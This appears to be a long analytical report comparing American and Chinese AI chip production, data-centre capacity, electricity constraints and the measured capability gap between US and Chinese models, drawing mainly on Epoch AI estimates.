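Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, and that Nvidia will make 5.9 million, up from the 4.5 million it sold in 2025. Huawei would then make about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, but its chips are less powerful. The average Nvidia chip has the computing power of about 3.9 Nvidia H100s, and the average Huawei chip about 0.6. Nvidia's output would therefore equal 23 million H100s and Huawei's 880,000, or just under 4 per cent as much. Across Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges, Huawei's total is at most 6 per cent of Nvidia's.

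Epoch AI calculated the Huawei figure from the number of chips each source of memory could support. The last column below converts Epoch's unit counts to H100e, at roughly 0.5 for each Ascend 950 and 0.8 for each 910C.

| Huawei chip | Source of memory | Units | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Chinese, slower than HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, from the stockpile and earlier smuggling | 430,000 | 340,000 |
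| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |

More than two-fifths of Huawei's computing power in 2026 depends on foreign memory, and most of that memory comes from a stockpile that Huawei can use only once.

The total of 1.5 million matches what Huawei expects to ship, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Epoch AI cites, but the mix is much less certain. The smuggling figures are the weakest part, and Epoch AI calls them highly speculative. It looked for unusual jumps in the revenue of two distributors of Samsung memory, treated the excess as smuggled HBM at $15 a gigabyte, and assumed that 80 per cent went to Huawei.

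### Why more memory would not close the gap by 2028

For 2028 Epoch AI assumes that the stockpile is gone and that Huawei uses only Chinese HBM. When memory limits production, the gap between the two companies is the product of two ratios:

Nvidia's output ÷ Huawei's output = ratio of usable HBM × ratio of compute per gigabyte

In 2026, if Huawei's foreign and slower memory is excluded, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei and gets 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte, so its total compute output is about 197 times Huawei's. In 2028, Nvidia has 11 times as much HBM and gets 9 times as much compute from each gigabyte, so its output is 99 times Huawei's, at nearly 100 million H100 equivalents against just under 1 million.

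The memory ratio improves because CXMT is expanding very fast. Epoch AI uses a SemiAnalysis forecast that CXMT will devote 100,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that turning a wafer into a finished chip takes five months, and that Huawei gets 65 per cent of the supply, with the rest going to Chinese rivals such as Cambricon.

Compute per gigabyte moves the other way as Nvidia switches to its Rubin Ultra chip. Epoch AI's central guess is that each chip will have 256 gigabytes of memory, but reports range from 192 gigabytes to a terabyte. If each chip needs more memory, Nvidia could make fewer chips from the same memory supply, and its lead over Huawei would be smaller. Even at the edges of its ranges, Epoch AI finds a gap of more than 20-fold. Measured by memory bandwidth, which favours Huawei, Huawei's projected 2028 output is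 3.2 per cent of Nvidia's.

The 1 per cent case also leaves out chips like the 950PR, which use slower memory and provide over two-fifths of Huawei's computing power in 2026. Huawei's published plans don't include more of them. If it did make another 750,000 in 2028, each twice as fast as a 950PR, that would add about 760,000 H100e, and Huawei would still be below 2 per cent.

Smuggling could add to Huawei's HBM supply. Epoch AI considers a case in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as its Chinese suppliers provide. It calls this implausible, as the HBM would cost more than $40 billion. Together with the domestic supply, the smuggled HBM would give Huawei about as much usable memory as Nvidia and raise its output elevenfold, to roughly 11 million H100e. That is still only 11 per cent of Nvidia's output, because Nvidia gets nine times as much compute from each gigabyte of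 HBM. The calculation also assumes that SMIC could make eleven times as many logic dies for Huawei.

In an optimistic scenario for 2030, with 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026, Epoch AI roughly estimates that Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100e a year. The upper figure would be twenty times its 2026 output. That increase would make a large difference to Chinese developers, but Huawei's output would still equal 12 to 18 per cent of Nvidia's projected output in 2028.

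### Other forecasts, and where they part

McGuire's forecast, made after the H200 announcement of December 2025, uses chip counts instead of a memory model. His median case has Huawei making 1 million chips in 2026 and 2 million in 2027, and his aggressive case doubles both figures. He expects Nvidia to make 6.75 million chips in 2026 and about 10 million in 2027. Huawei's total computing power would be under 3 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 in the median case and 4 per cent in the aggressive case, falling to 1 or 2 per cent in 2027.

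Huawei has since done better than his median case. For 2025 he thought 400,000 chips likely and treated 800,000 as extreme because it was twice the highest public estimate, but Epoch AI later arrived at 800,000. For 2026, Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million is midway between his two cases. However, Nvidia's chips are improving so quickly that an error of a factor of two in Huawei's unit count changes the share by only a couple of percentage points.

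The Institute for Progress (2026), a Washington think tank, has a lower estimate of Chinese output. It calculated in March that the H200 rule could allow exports of up to one million chips, and that these would provide about four times the computing power China could manufacture in 2026. One H200 counts as one H100e, so this implies Chinese production of roughly 250,000 H100e, less than a third of Epoch AI's figure for Huawei alone. Estimates depend heavily on what counts as Chinese production. Epoch AI's figure is 120,000 H100e for chips with Chinese HBM and 500,000 for chips with any Chinese memory.

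More optimistic assessments of Chinese capacity tend to start from announcements, prototypes or patents. Huawei has announced a cluster of more than 520,000 Ascend 950DTs, but Epoch AI expects it to make 320,000 of those chips in all of 2026. Transformer's *Don't fall for China's chip propaganda* compares the same announcement with a SemiAnalysis forecast that CXMT would make enough HBM for at most 300,000 910Cs in 2026. It suggests that China may exaggerate its independence before trade talks to win access to better American chips. The consultancy Futurum takes Chinese competition more seriously, and its *Escape Velocity* (2026) describes viable Chinese chips at scale as the largest single threat to Nvidia's monopoly.

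Tricontinental (2026), a left-wing research institute, emphasises lithography, citing a Reuters report that Chinese scientists built a working EUV prototype in 2025 that can generate 13.5-nanometre light. The prototype is an achievement in the part of the supply chain where China is weakest. But a factory needs a machine that prints wafers accurately all day for years, and Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese EUV machines to matter until after 2030. The Portulans Institute points to China's strength in patents for stacking memory, and thinks China might be able to make complete AI chips if it weren't for lithography.

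The main disagreement about the next two years is over how fast CXMT can produce good HBM in volume. Huawei can ship several million powerful chips in 2027 only if CXMT far exceeds the SemiAnalysis forecast or smuggling is much larger than it appears. By 2028, faster memory production is no longer enough to support an optimistic forecast for Huawei, as the smuggling case shows. Huawei would also have to get far more computing power out of each chip, and there are few ways to do that without EUV.

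### Huawei's plan to stack logic

Until 2030 Huawei will rely mostly on packaging to improve its chips' performance. It plans a fourfold gain from the Ascend 950 to the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, but SMIC's next process adds only about 20 per cent to transistor density. Most of the remaining gain has to come from larger dies or more dies per package, and both make failures more expensive.

Huawei's longer-term plan, which it calls LogicFolding, is to stack one layer of logic on top of another. The transistors stay the same size, but each square millimetre of the chip's footprint holds more of them. Signals can also take a short vertical path instead of crossing the die. Huawei is starting with its Kirin phone chips, and reports that the first folded one, in 2026, has 54 per cent more transistors per square millimetre than its predecessor. It also reports 41 per cent lower power use and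 a 13 per cent higher clock speed, but it measured these at different settings, and a customer can't have both at once.

Stacking is easier with phone chips than with AI chips. A phone chip is small and draws perhaps 10 watts, whereas an AI chip is several times larger and draws hundreds of watts, and heat from the lower layer has to escape through the upper one. Larger dies also reduce yield. At the defect rate in the earlier example, half of all two-layer stacks of Kirin-sized dies would work, but fewer than 2 per cent of stacks of 800-square-millimetre dies would. Huawei could test dies before joining them to avoid bonding good ones to defective ones, but the joint can still fail.

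YMTC, a Chinese maker of storage chips, already uses hybrid bonding, which joins copper pads on two layers directly. Export controls don't cover most of the bonding machines, so Huawei's suppliers can buy them from Besi of the Netherlands and EV Group of Austria. China's share of Besi's sales rose from about 27 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 45 per cent in the last quarter. Restricting these machines later would therefore hurt China, though Chinese toolmakers are working on replacements.

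The first Ascend chip with stacked logic is due in 2030. Huawei aims to match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031, which probably requires a third layer, since two layers of SMIC's present transistors can't reach it. If stacking works at scale, it would narrow the gap in compute per gigabyte of memory, which more memory can't close. It would not necessarily give China much more computing power in total. A two-layer chip uses twice as much silicon, so SMIC's wafer output could replace memory as the limit. Nvidia is also expected to stack logic in its Feynman chips in 2028, two years before Huawei, using a 1.6-nanometre process.

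### What a Taiwan disruption would do to each side

In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. It traced chips through input-output tables to model a shock to Taiwan's supply and a decoupling of the two economies.

An input-output table records what each industry buys from every other industry. Suppose a carmaker spends 5 cents of each dollar of output on electronics, and the electronics company spends 10 cents of each dollar on Taiwanese chips. The carmaker imports nothing from Taiwan, but half a cent of every dollar of its output still depends on Taiwanese chips. Economists add up such links along every chain of suppliers. If the matrix A holds each industry's purchases per dollar of output, the total requirement is

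I + A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹

where I, the identity matrix, stands for the final product itself and each further power of A adds another tier of suppliers. An OECD working paper, *Vulnerabilities in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, uses tables of this kind to study chips. They can change the picture a good deal. Baldwin, Freeman and Theodorakopoulos (2023), in *Hidden Exposure*, found that American dependence on foreign suppliers, and on China in particular, is much larger than ordinary trade statistics suggest.

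China's higher exposure makes sense because it assembles much of the world's electronics and imports many of the chips inside them. But the method measures exposure in dollars, so it can understate dependence on inexpensive chips, even though a missing $1 chip can stop production of a $30,000 car. It also covers whole economies, where AI is only one of many uses for chips.

Estimates of the total damage also show China losing more than America, but by a smaller margin. Insurance Journal (2026) reports a Bloomberg Economics scenario in which a war over Taiwan cuts China's GDP by 11 per cent in the first year and America's by 6.6 per cent. Finviz cites a 2022 industry study that put the losses from a blockade at 16 per cent for China and 11 per cent for America. These scenarios include more than the loss of chips. In Bloomberg's, South Korea loses 23 per cent of GDP and Japan 14.7 per cent,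 so two countries that the American chip industry relies on would lose a larger share of GDP than either rival.

A conflict over Taiwan would probably disrupt American AI chip production more than Chinese production. Nearly all of Nvidia's 2026 production, equivalent to 23 million H100 chips, depends on TSMC, and most of it would stop. Huawei no longer has legal access to TSMC. Once it has used up its old stock of dies, it could go on making chips at SMIC for as long as SMIC's foreign machines kept working. American companies would keep the chips they already had, so their lead in installed capacity would last for some years, but their lead in new production would largely disappear. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* treats a conflict as a threat to the future of the American AI industry.

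Analysts disagree about whom this dependence restrains. Pham and Scholten (2026), in *The Chain of Peace*, raise the possibility that ASML's machines could do more than aircraft carriers to deter a war over Taiwan. RAND's older study, *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability*, concluded that the dependence might give China an asymmetric advantage, because without alternative factories the United States would have no good response even to a peaceful unification. The economic models show larger losses for China, but a government that cares enough about Taiwan may accept an 11 per cent loss more readily than its opponent accepts 6.6 per cent. New American factories would weaken RAND's argument, but ITIF projects that the United States will still make less than a third of the most advanced chips in 2032.

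## Who owns, hosts and uses the world's AI computing capacity

A chip that Nvidia designed in California may belong to a Singaporean company, sit in a Malaysian data centre and run a Chinese developer's model. A country's share of the world's AI compute therefore depends on whether one counts chips by designer, owner, location or user.

| Chips counted by | American position | Date |
|---|---|---|
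| Designer | About 96% | End of 2025 |
| Owner | 71% for five hyperscalers alone | End of 2025 |
| Location | 72% | Delivered since 2022 |
| User | Top five labs have about ten times the compute of China's top five | Projected for the end of 2026 |

### Designers, owners and hosts

American Action Forum divides the 96 per cent into 67 for Nvidia, 18 for Google and 11 for Amazon. Adding AMD, another American designer, would raise the share slightly. The figure is better read as a measure of how much the world's existing stock depends on American designs than as capacity that American firms control, which is how the think tank describes it. Nvidia gives up control of most chips when it sells them, and the count treats every Nvidia chip in a Chinese data centre as American.

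Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) assigns chips to owners using company accounts, analysts' estimates and reported purchases. Google owns the most, about 5 million H100e, or a quarter of the world's total, and nearly 4 million of that is its own TPUs. The hyperscalers' 71 per cent is a minimum for American ownership because it leaves out CoreWeave, an American company that rents out Nvidia chips, and SpaceX, which acquired the AI developer xAI and its data centres.

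The 72 per cent of compute delivered to the United States covers a different set of chips from those the hyperscalers own, because the hyperscalers have many data centres abroad and many of the chips in the United States belong to other companies. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, puts the share of compute on European territory at roughly 5 per cent.

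Companies' shares of the general cloud market are a poor guide to who owns, hosts or uses AI compute. They measure revenue from renting out all kinds of computers, much of it for storage, databases and websites. Amazon, Microsoft and Google lead that market, and Epoch AI thinks they almost certainly lead in renting out AI chips too. But Meta, which owns about a tenth of the world's AI compute, has no cloud business, so it has no share of that market. Google owns the most AI compute but gives only about half of it to its cloud arm. Microsoft rents some chips from smaller companies and rents them out again, so its cloud sales include compute it doesn't own.

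### Why China's share is 5, 10 or 15 per cent

Published figures for China's share range from about 5 to about 15 per cent, mostly because they include different things. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by the Chinese technology and policy newsletter ChinaTalk, adds up the chips from every identifiable source, mostly to the end of 2025. The table below gives running totals of its estimates, each divided by 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e), Epoch AI's estimate of all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025.

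| Chips counted as Chinese | Running total (H100e) | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips, and legal purchases from Nvidia and AMD | 1.2 million | 6% |
| Plus chips from other Chinese designers | 1.4 million | 7% |
| Plus smuggled chips | 1.8 million | 9% |
| Plus chips rented abroad | 2.8 million | 14% |

Epoch AI's ownership figure for China, just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, has nearly the same coverage as the top row. It excludes smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and chips from smaller Chinese designers such as Cambricon.

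Epoch AI's other figure, about 10 per cent, is for chips that have ended up in China since 2022. It is close to the table's 9 per cent for everything physically in the country. Epoch AI based it partly on customs records, which can include some smuggled chips because Chinese officials may log the arrival of a server that the sending country never logged as an export. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

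Chips rented abroad bring China's total to 14 per cent of the world's compute, but they are the least certain part of it. ChinaTalk's 90 per cent range for the total is 1.8 to 4.8 million H100e, or 9 to 24 per cent of the world's compute. A second ChinaTalk estimate, worked backwards from the compute needed to train and serve China's models, also came to about 2.8 million. The two authors compared results only after finishing, so the agreement is somewhat reassuring, though two estimates this uncertain could also agree by chance.

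The best-known estimate of China's share, 15 per cent, comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Pilz, Sanders and colleagues. It counted large systems by location in March 2025, using a dataset that covered 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* gives a similar split for 2024, with about 75 per cent for the United States and 15 for China. China's share has fallen since, because American companies have been buying chips faster. But the difference between the 15 per cent for early 2025 and Epoch AI's 5 per cent for the end of that year is largely due to a change of definition.

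China's measured share also depends on the unit. Europe 2031 uses Epoch AI's ownership data to put it at about 5 per cent in H100 equivalents but 11.5 per cent in gigawatts, because Chinese chips use more power for the same computing.

The Chinese government's total is also compatible with these estimates if it counts 16-bit operations. Trivium China (2026), a research firm, reports that Inner Mongolia has 277 exaFLOPS of AI compute, about 17 per cent of the national total. That implies roughly 1,600 exaFLOPS nationwide, which would be 1.6 million H100e if the operations are 16-bit and half that if they are 8-bit. The 16-bit reading fits better, because under the 8-bit reading Inner Mongolia would have had about 140,000 H100e in May 2026, while Epoch AI estimates that just two of its data centres had more than 160,000.

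All of these figures could be too low. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat their own Chinese data as a lower bound because it includes only verified systems. On present evidence, the best central estimate is that Chinese companies can use 14 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. They would have 9 or 10 per cent without foreign data centres.

### How much compute individual labs can use

OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, own very few of the chips they use, so these two leading AI developers barely appear in a count by owner. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity each lab could use at the end of 2025, regardless of who owned the chips.

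OpenAI's compute is the easiest to estimate because the company disclosed the power capacity of the data centres it rents, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts the last figure to about 1.7 million H100e. It estimates that Anthropic had 1 million or more and xAI had 600,000 to 700,000. Compute for AI development at Google and Meta is harder to estimate because both companies also use AI chips to choose the advertisements and posts that people see. Epoch AI guesses that Google DeepMind, the lab that builds the Gemini models, had slightly under half of Google's compute, and that Meta's lab had roughly half of Meta's 2.3 million H100e. Google owned about three times as much compute as OpenAI rented, but Epoch AI isn't sure that DeepMind had more available than OpenAI.

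These estimates total 6 to 7 million H100e for the five labs, less than half of the compute then in operation. The rest went to smaller developers, companies running open-weight models, recommender systems, and AI for images, biology and robotics.

The Institute for Progress projects that the top five American labs will have about ten times as much compute as the top five Chinese labs at the end of 2026. That is plausible on Epoch AI's and ChinaTalk's numbers, but only because American labs are growing so fast. If the five American labs triple their compute during 2026, as the world did in 2025, they will have about 20 million H100e. A tenfold gap would mean the five Chinese labs had 2 million, compared with the 2.8 million that ChinaTalk found for all Chinese users at the end of 2025. The gap was probably smaller then, because a tenfold gap would have meant that the top five Chinese labs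 were using less than a quarter of China's compute.

A company can also use compute that a competitor owns. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Tennessee with about 300,000 H100e, and part of the larger Colossus 2. Colossus 1 alone could add as much as 30 per cent to the compute Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

OpenAI and Anthropic cannot go on outgrowing the industry for long. Together they used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Suppose they start at 20 per cent and quadruple their compute each year while the world's stock triples. Their share then rises by a third each year:

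share after n years = 20% × (4/3)ⁿ

The leading labs' share of the world's AI computing capacity reaches about 36 per cent after two years and 84 per cent after five. After that, their capacity could grow only as fast as chipmakers produce chips. Part of its recent growth has come from taking a larger share of the world total, and that source of growth will run out.

A model built by a lab in one country can also be run by someone in another. The large American clouds all offer open-weight models alongside those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that American chips and cloud services thereby give Chinese models a platform to spread. When a German company runs a Chinese model on Amazon's servers, the computing counts as American by both chip designer and owner, even though the model is Chinese.

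### A study of 775 data centres outside the United States

Many governments want AI data centres on their own territory so that the centres fall under their laws. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) examines how far this works, using data on 775 existing and planned projects worth about $360 billion. The researchers searched for projects in 193 countries during 2024, found some in 123, and recorded 26 variables for each project, including its value and operator.

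The study says a host country can claim authority over a data centre because the building is on its territory, and the operator's home country can because states may regulate their own companies abroad. The researchers count a company as an operator if it runs the site or provides cloud services from it, but not if it only supplies money or equipment. They also recorded whose chips each project uses, since a project also depends on the country that controls exports of its chips. A government that wants full control of a site needs authority over the territory, the operator and the chip exports, and no AI project in the study outside the United States clearly offers all three. Every project whose chips the researchers could identify used American designs.

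American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects but 48 per cent of the total value, because they tend to run the biggest ones. They operated 27 per cent of the AI projects and 56 per cent of the value of those projects. Chinese companies operated 8 per cent of all projects and 5 per cent of the value. The paper concludes that foreign companies operate about 53 per cent of the value, but this figure is the sum of the American and Chinese shares, and most of the Chinese share is in China, where Chinese companies are not foreign. The correct figure is closer to 49 per cent.

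To estimate how much of the world's compute the US government could claim authority over, Richardson and colleagues start with a market research firm's estimate that 54 per cent of hyperscale data-centre capacity is in the United States. They then add the American-operated share of the other 46 per cent:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) = 0.76

Using the 56 per cent figure for AI projects gives 80 per cent. But the 54 per cent figure is for large data centres in general, and AI chips are more concentrated in the United States. According to Epoch AI's location figures, 72 per cent of AI compute is in the United States and about 18 per cent is in other countries, excluding China. The same method gives 0.72 + (0.18 × 0.56), or 82 per cent.

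The true figure could be much higher or lower. The researchers found no operator for 36 per cent of the value. If American companies run all of it, their share of the value outside the United States would be 84 per cent instead of 48. But the sample certainly misses many Chinese sites, and including them would lower the American share. The researchers also had to use a project's cost as a stand-in for its computing capacity. Their search for "sovereign compute projects" may have over-represented the sites that governments like to announce, compared with ordinary commercial ones.

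The Sines campus in Portugal counts toward Portugal's compute by location, Britain's by owner, and America's by user and chip designer. Nscale, a British company, owns the AI chips there, and Microsoft uses them. Epoch AI estimates that the site had 32,000 H100e in April 2026 and projects 470,000 by September 2027. Further expansion depends partly on American export policy because the chips are Nvidia's. Portugal and the European Union have authority over the site because of its location, and Britain has a claim through Nscale. By the study's rule, the site also counts as American-operated if Microsoft provides cloud services from it.

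The Gulf formally has more control over its largest project, Stargate UAE, because the Emirati company G42 owns it. Epoch AI expects the site to reach 250,000 H100 equivalents in December 2026 and 2 million by 2028. But its user is OpenAI, so even there a large increase in the host country's compute goes first to an American lab.

### The largest data centres

The size of a single site matters most for training, because a very large model is easier to train on chips that are close together. The table compares the three largest American sites, by computing capacity, with two of the largest in China. It uses Epoch AI's estimates, which are based on satellite images, permits and company statements.

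| Site | Owner of the chips | H100e | Power for computing | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceX | 1,112,000 | 946 MW | 1,180 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 1,019,000 | 824 MW | 1,240 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 818,000 | 1,037 MW | 790 |
| Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia | Possibly ByteDance | 123,000 | 221 MW | 560 |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 81,000 | 170 MW | 480 |

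Huawei's Horinger centre has 7 per cent of Colossus 2's computing capacity but 18 per cent of its power capacity. Using Horinger to compare the two countries is slightly unfair to China, because it isn't China's largest site. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a site 50 per cent larger, and Alibaba's centre at Zhangbei has about 130,000 H100e, though that is still only 12 per cent of Colossus 2's computing capacity.

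These figures are all approximate. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, about four in five of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* bases its finding that a building is in use partly on coloured streaks in satellite images, caused by moving fans on the cooling towers. Errors of a factor of 1.4 in opposite directions could roughly halve or double the ratio between two sites, but they couldn't remove a gap of nine to one.

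The largest tracked site outside the United States is DayOne's Nusajaya campus in Johor, Malaysia. Epoch AI estimates that it has 473 megawatts of power for computing, more than Ulanqab and Horinger combined. In June, Epoch AI projected that the campus would have 490,000 H100e by October 2026, about four times as much as any tracked site in China. Epoch AI doesn't name the campus's user. ChinaTalk reports that ByteDance uses a large Oracle cluster in Johor, and calls that cluster the biggest uncertainty in its count of the computing capacity Chinese companies rent abroad.

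Chinese sites are growing, but American ones are adding more capacity. Epoch AI expects Ulanqab to triple to 388,000 H100e in the second half of 2027 and Horinger to reach 141,000 in early 2028. In June it projected that Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana would reach 3.7 million by the start of 2028. Ulanqab would then have about a tenth of the largest American site's capacity, about the same proportion as now.

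### Does electricity limit America more than China?

China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, and Stanford's AI Index puts it ahead in energy infrastructure, as The Next Web (2026) reports. Some observers conclude that China will overtake the United States in compute once American companies run out of power.

Expanding AI computing capacity will take more new power in the United States than in China. Huawei is expected to produce 880,000 H100e in 2026. At about 500 H100e per megawatt, which is typical of the two Inner Mongolian sites, all of those chips would need less than 2 gigawatts. Nvidia is expected to produce 23 million H100e. If 72 per cent of that goes to the United States and runs as efficiently as Colossus 2, it will need about 14 gigawatts, plus another 20 to 50 per cent for cooling and other equipment. The United States therefore has to find at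 least seven times as much new power for Nvidia's chips as China does for Huawei's, from a grid less than half the size.

So far, however, American companies have found the power they need. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the power capacity of the largest single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Microsoft is building a site in Wisconsin that Epoch AI expects to reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028, more than twice the capacity of today's largest. Where the grid is slow to connect a site, its owner can install gas turbines, and Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) counts turbine makers as part of the AI supply chain when it compares American and Chinese strengths. TSMC's chief executive has also said that the shortage is of wafers, not power.

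Chinese developers haven't built noticeably faster than American ones. The first building at Ulanqab took about 15 months from land clearing to operation, and the first at Horinger took 20. This comparison somewhat favors the United States because Epoch AI includes a planned site only once construction has begun, so its data omit American projects that never got a power connection.

For China the scarce input is chips. TIME quotes Liang Wenfeng, the chief executive of DeepSeek, saying in 2024 that his company's problem was bans on chip shipments, not money. Plentiful electricity makes inefficient chips cheaper to run, but it doesn't help Huawei make more of them. *China's AI compute centers*, by the consultancy Sinolytics, cites reports that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia offer electricity subsidies of up to 50 per cent to large data centres that use domestic chips. Such sites may need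 the subsidies for some time. Epoch AI expects a building due to open at Horinger in early 2028 to use Ascend 950DT chips and to provide only about 270 H100e per megawatt, little more than half the site's present average. Useful work per megawatt should fall by less than that, because the 950DT has faster memory than its predecessor and H100e doesn't count memory speed.

The balance could change by the early 2030s. Europe 2031 forecasts that the world will have about 370 gigawatts of AI compute in 2031, up from 30 at the start of 2026. It puts a little under 70 per cent of that in the United States, or roughly 250 gigawatts, which is half of the average load on the American grid today. The forecast treats chipmaking machines as the main constraint and has no separate limit for electricity, so the American figure may be too high. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, in a discussion titled *Serving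 LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, sees a serious chance that China will overtake the United States after 2030 if American companies run short of power and China learns to make its own EUV machines. Both would probably have to happen, because even if a power shortage slowed American growth, China would still need the chips to catch up. Europe 2031 gives China about 15 per cent of the world total, or 55 gigawatts, which its grid could supply far more easily than the American grid could supply 250.

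## How the gap between American and Chinese models is measured

American labs have several times as much compute as their Chinese competitors, but their models are ahead by less than that suggests, and in spring 2026 it was hard to tell how much less. In April, Stanford's AI Index put the best American model 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one. On 1 May the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US Commerce Department, reported that China was about eight months behind.

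Both figures came from real data. The first is a difference between two popularity ratings. The second is a capability lag, the time between one developer reaching a level of capability and another reaching it. Analysts also compare countries by the compute that went into their models, the money the models earn and how much people use them.

### Training compute

Outsiders have to guess the training compute of most closed models, but they can estimate it fairly well for open-weight models, because their developers usually publish the model's size and the amount of text it was trained on.

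Training compute is a poor guide to capability when models come from different years, because better methods keep increasing the capability developers get from the same amount of compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations to train V4 Pro, its flagship of April 2026. That is less than half of what OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2023, but V4 Pro is far more capable. V4 Pro also scores about the same on Epoch AI's capability index as GPT-5, which OpenAI released eight months earlier and trained with nearly seven times as much compute, though Epoch AI labels the GPT-5 compute figure speculative.

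### Arena ratings and the 2.7 per cent

The AI Index took its figure from Arena, a website where a user types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. Arena turns millions of these votes into a rating for each model. According to Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points in March 2026, 2.7 per cent more than ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0. The Chinese model therefore had about 1,464 points, or 39 fewer.

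Only the gap in points has a meaning. On a rating scale of this kind, which comes from chess, the chance that users prefer the higher-rated model is

chance = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−gap ÷ 400))

For a gap of 39 points this gives 0.556, so users prefer the American model in about 56 per cent of comparisons. The percentage difference between the ratings depends on where the scale starts, which is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would reduce the difference to 1.6 per cent, and subtracting 1,000 would raise it to 8.4 per cent, without changing how often users prefer the American model.

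The same figures show that the American lead grew between February 2025 and March 2026. In February 2025 DeepSeek's R1 had 1,400 points and trailed OpenAI's o1 by 0.4 per cent, or about six points. Thirteen months later the gap was more than six times as large. Tunguz (2026), an investor who charts Arena ratings of open-weight and closed models, sees a similar pattern, in which the two groups were close for nearly a year after R1 and closed models then pulled away.

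A 56 per cent preference can also be consistent with a large difference in ability. Both models answer many requests well, and users choose between those answers almost at random. If Claude gave a clearly better answer to one request in nine and users chose at random on the other eight, it would win 56 per cent of the time. That one request might be the only one a company would pay much for. On the other hand, people may prefer an answer for its tone or layout, so some of the gap may not reflect ability.

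### Merging many tests into one score

Benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with known answers or automatic checks, measure ability more directly, but their scores are hard to combine. A simple average gives a five-point gain on an easy test the same weight as one on a very hard test, and averages are not comparable when models have taken different tests.

Epoch AI and CAISI both borrow a solution from school examinations, called item response theory. Suppose two students sit different papers that share some questions. The shared questions show which paper was harder, and an examiner can then put both students on one scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) treats each AI model as a student and assumes that its score on a benchmark follows the formula

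expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty (the capability needed to score 50 per cent), and the slope s is how sharply scores rise as capability increases. A computer searches for the values of C, D and s that best reproduce all the scores. Epoch AI fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, so its zero point is arbitrary, as Arena's is.

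CAISI's version gives each individual task its own difficulty but leaves out the slope, so it assumes that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally well. It gives equal weight to five fields (cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each benchmark within a field. A model that leads another by 200 points on CAISI's scale has three times the odds of solving a given task.

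Both methods summarize a model's abilities in a single number, which works best when those abilities improve together. A model that is excellent at programming and weak at mathematics can get the same score as one that is average at both.

To convert a gap in scores into months, analysts find when the best American model first reached the score that the best Chinese model has now. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), calls the time since then the backward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap is the time China will need to reach today's American level. It is a forecast, and it can be much longer than the backward-looking gap if American models have just made a large jump.

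### Why an eight-point gap became four months

In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models, nearly all of them Chinese, trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 ECI points, or four months. But Epoch AI also finds that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced models that reason at length before answering. At that rate, gaining 8 points should take nearly seven months rather than four.

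Most of the difference comes from the rule for deciding when one model has caught up with another. ECI scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI draws many random samples from its collection of benchmark results and recalculates the index for each. It treats an open-weight model as having caught up with an older closed model if the open-weight model scores higher in at least 5 per cent of the samples, so a model can count as having caught up even when it probably still trails. When Epoch AI instead requires the open-weight model's best estimate to be higher, the lag grows to six months.

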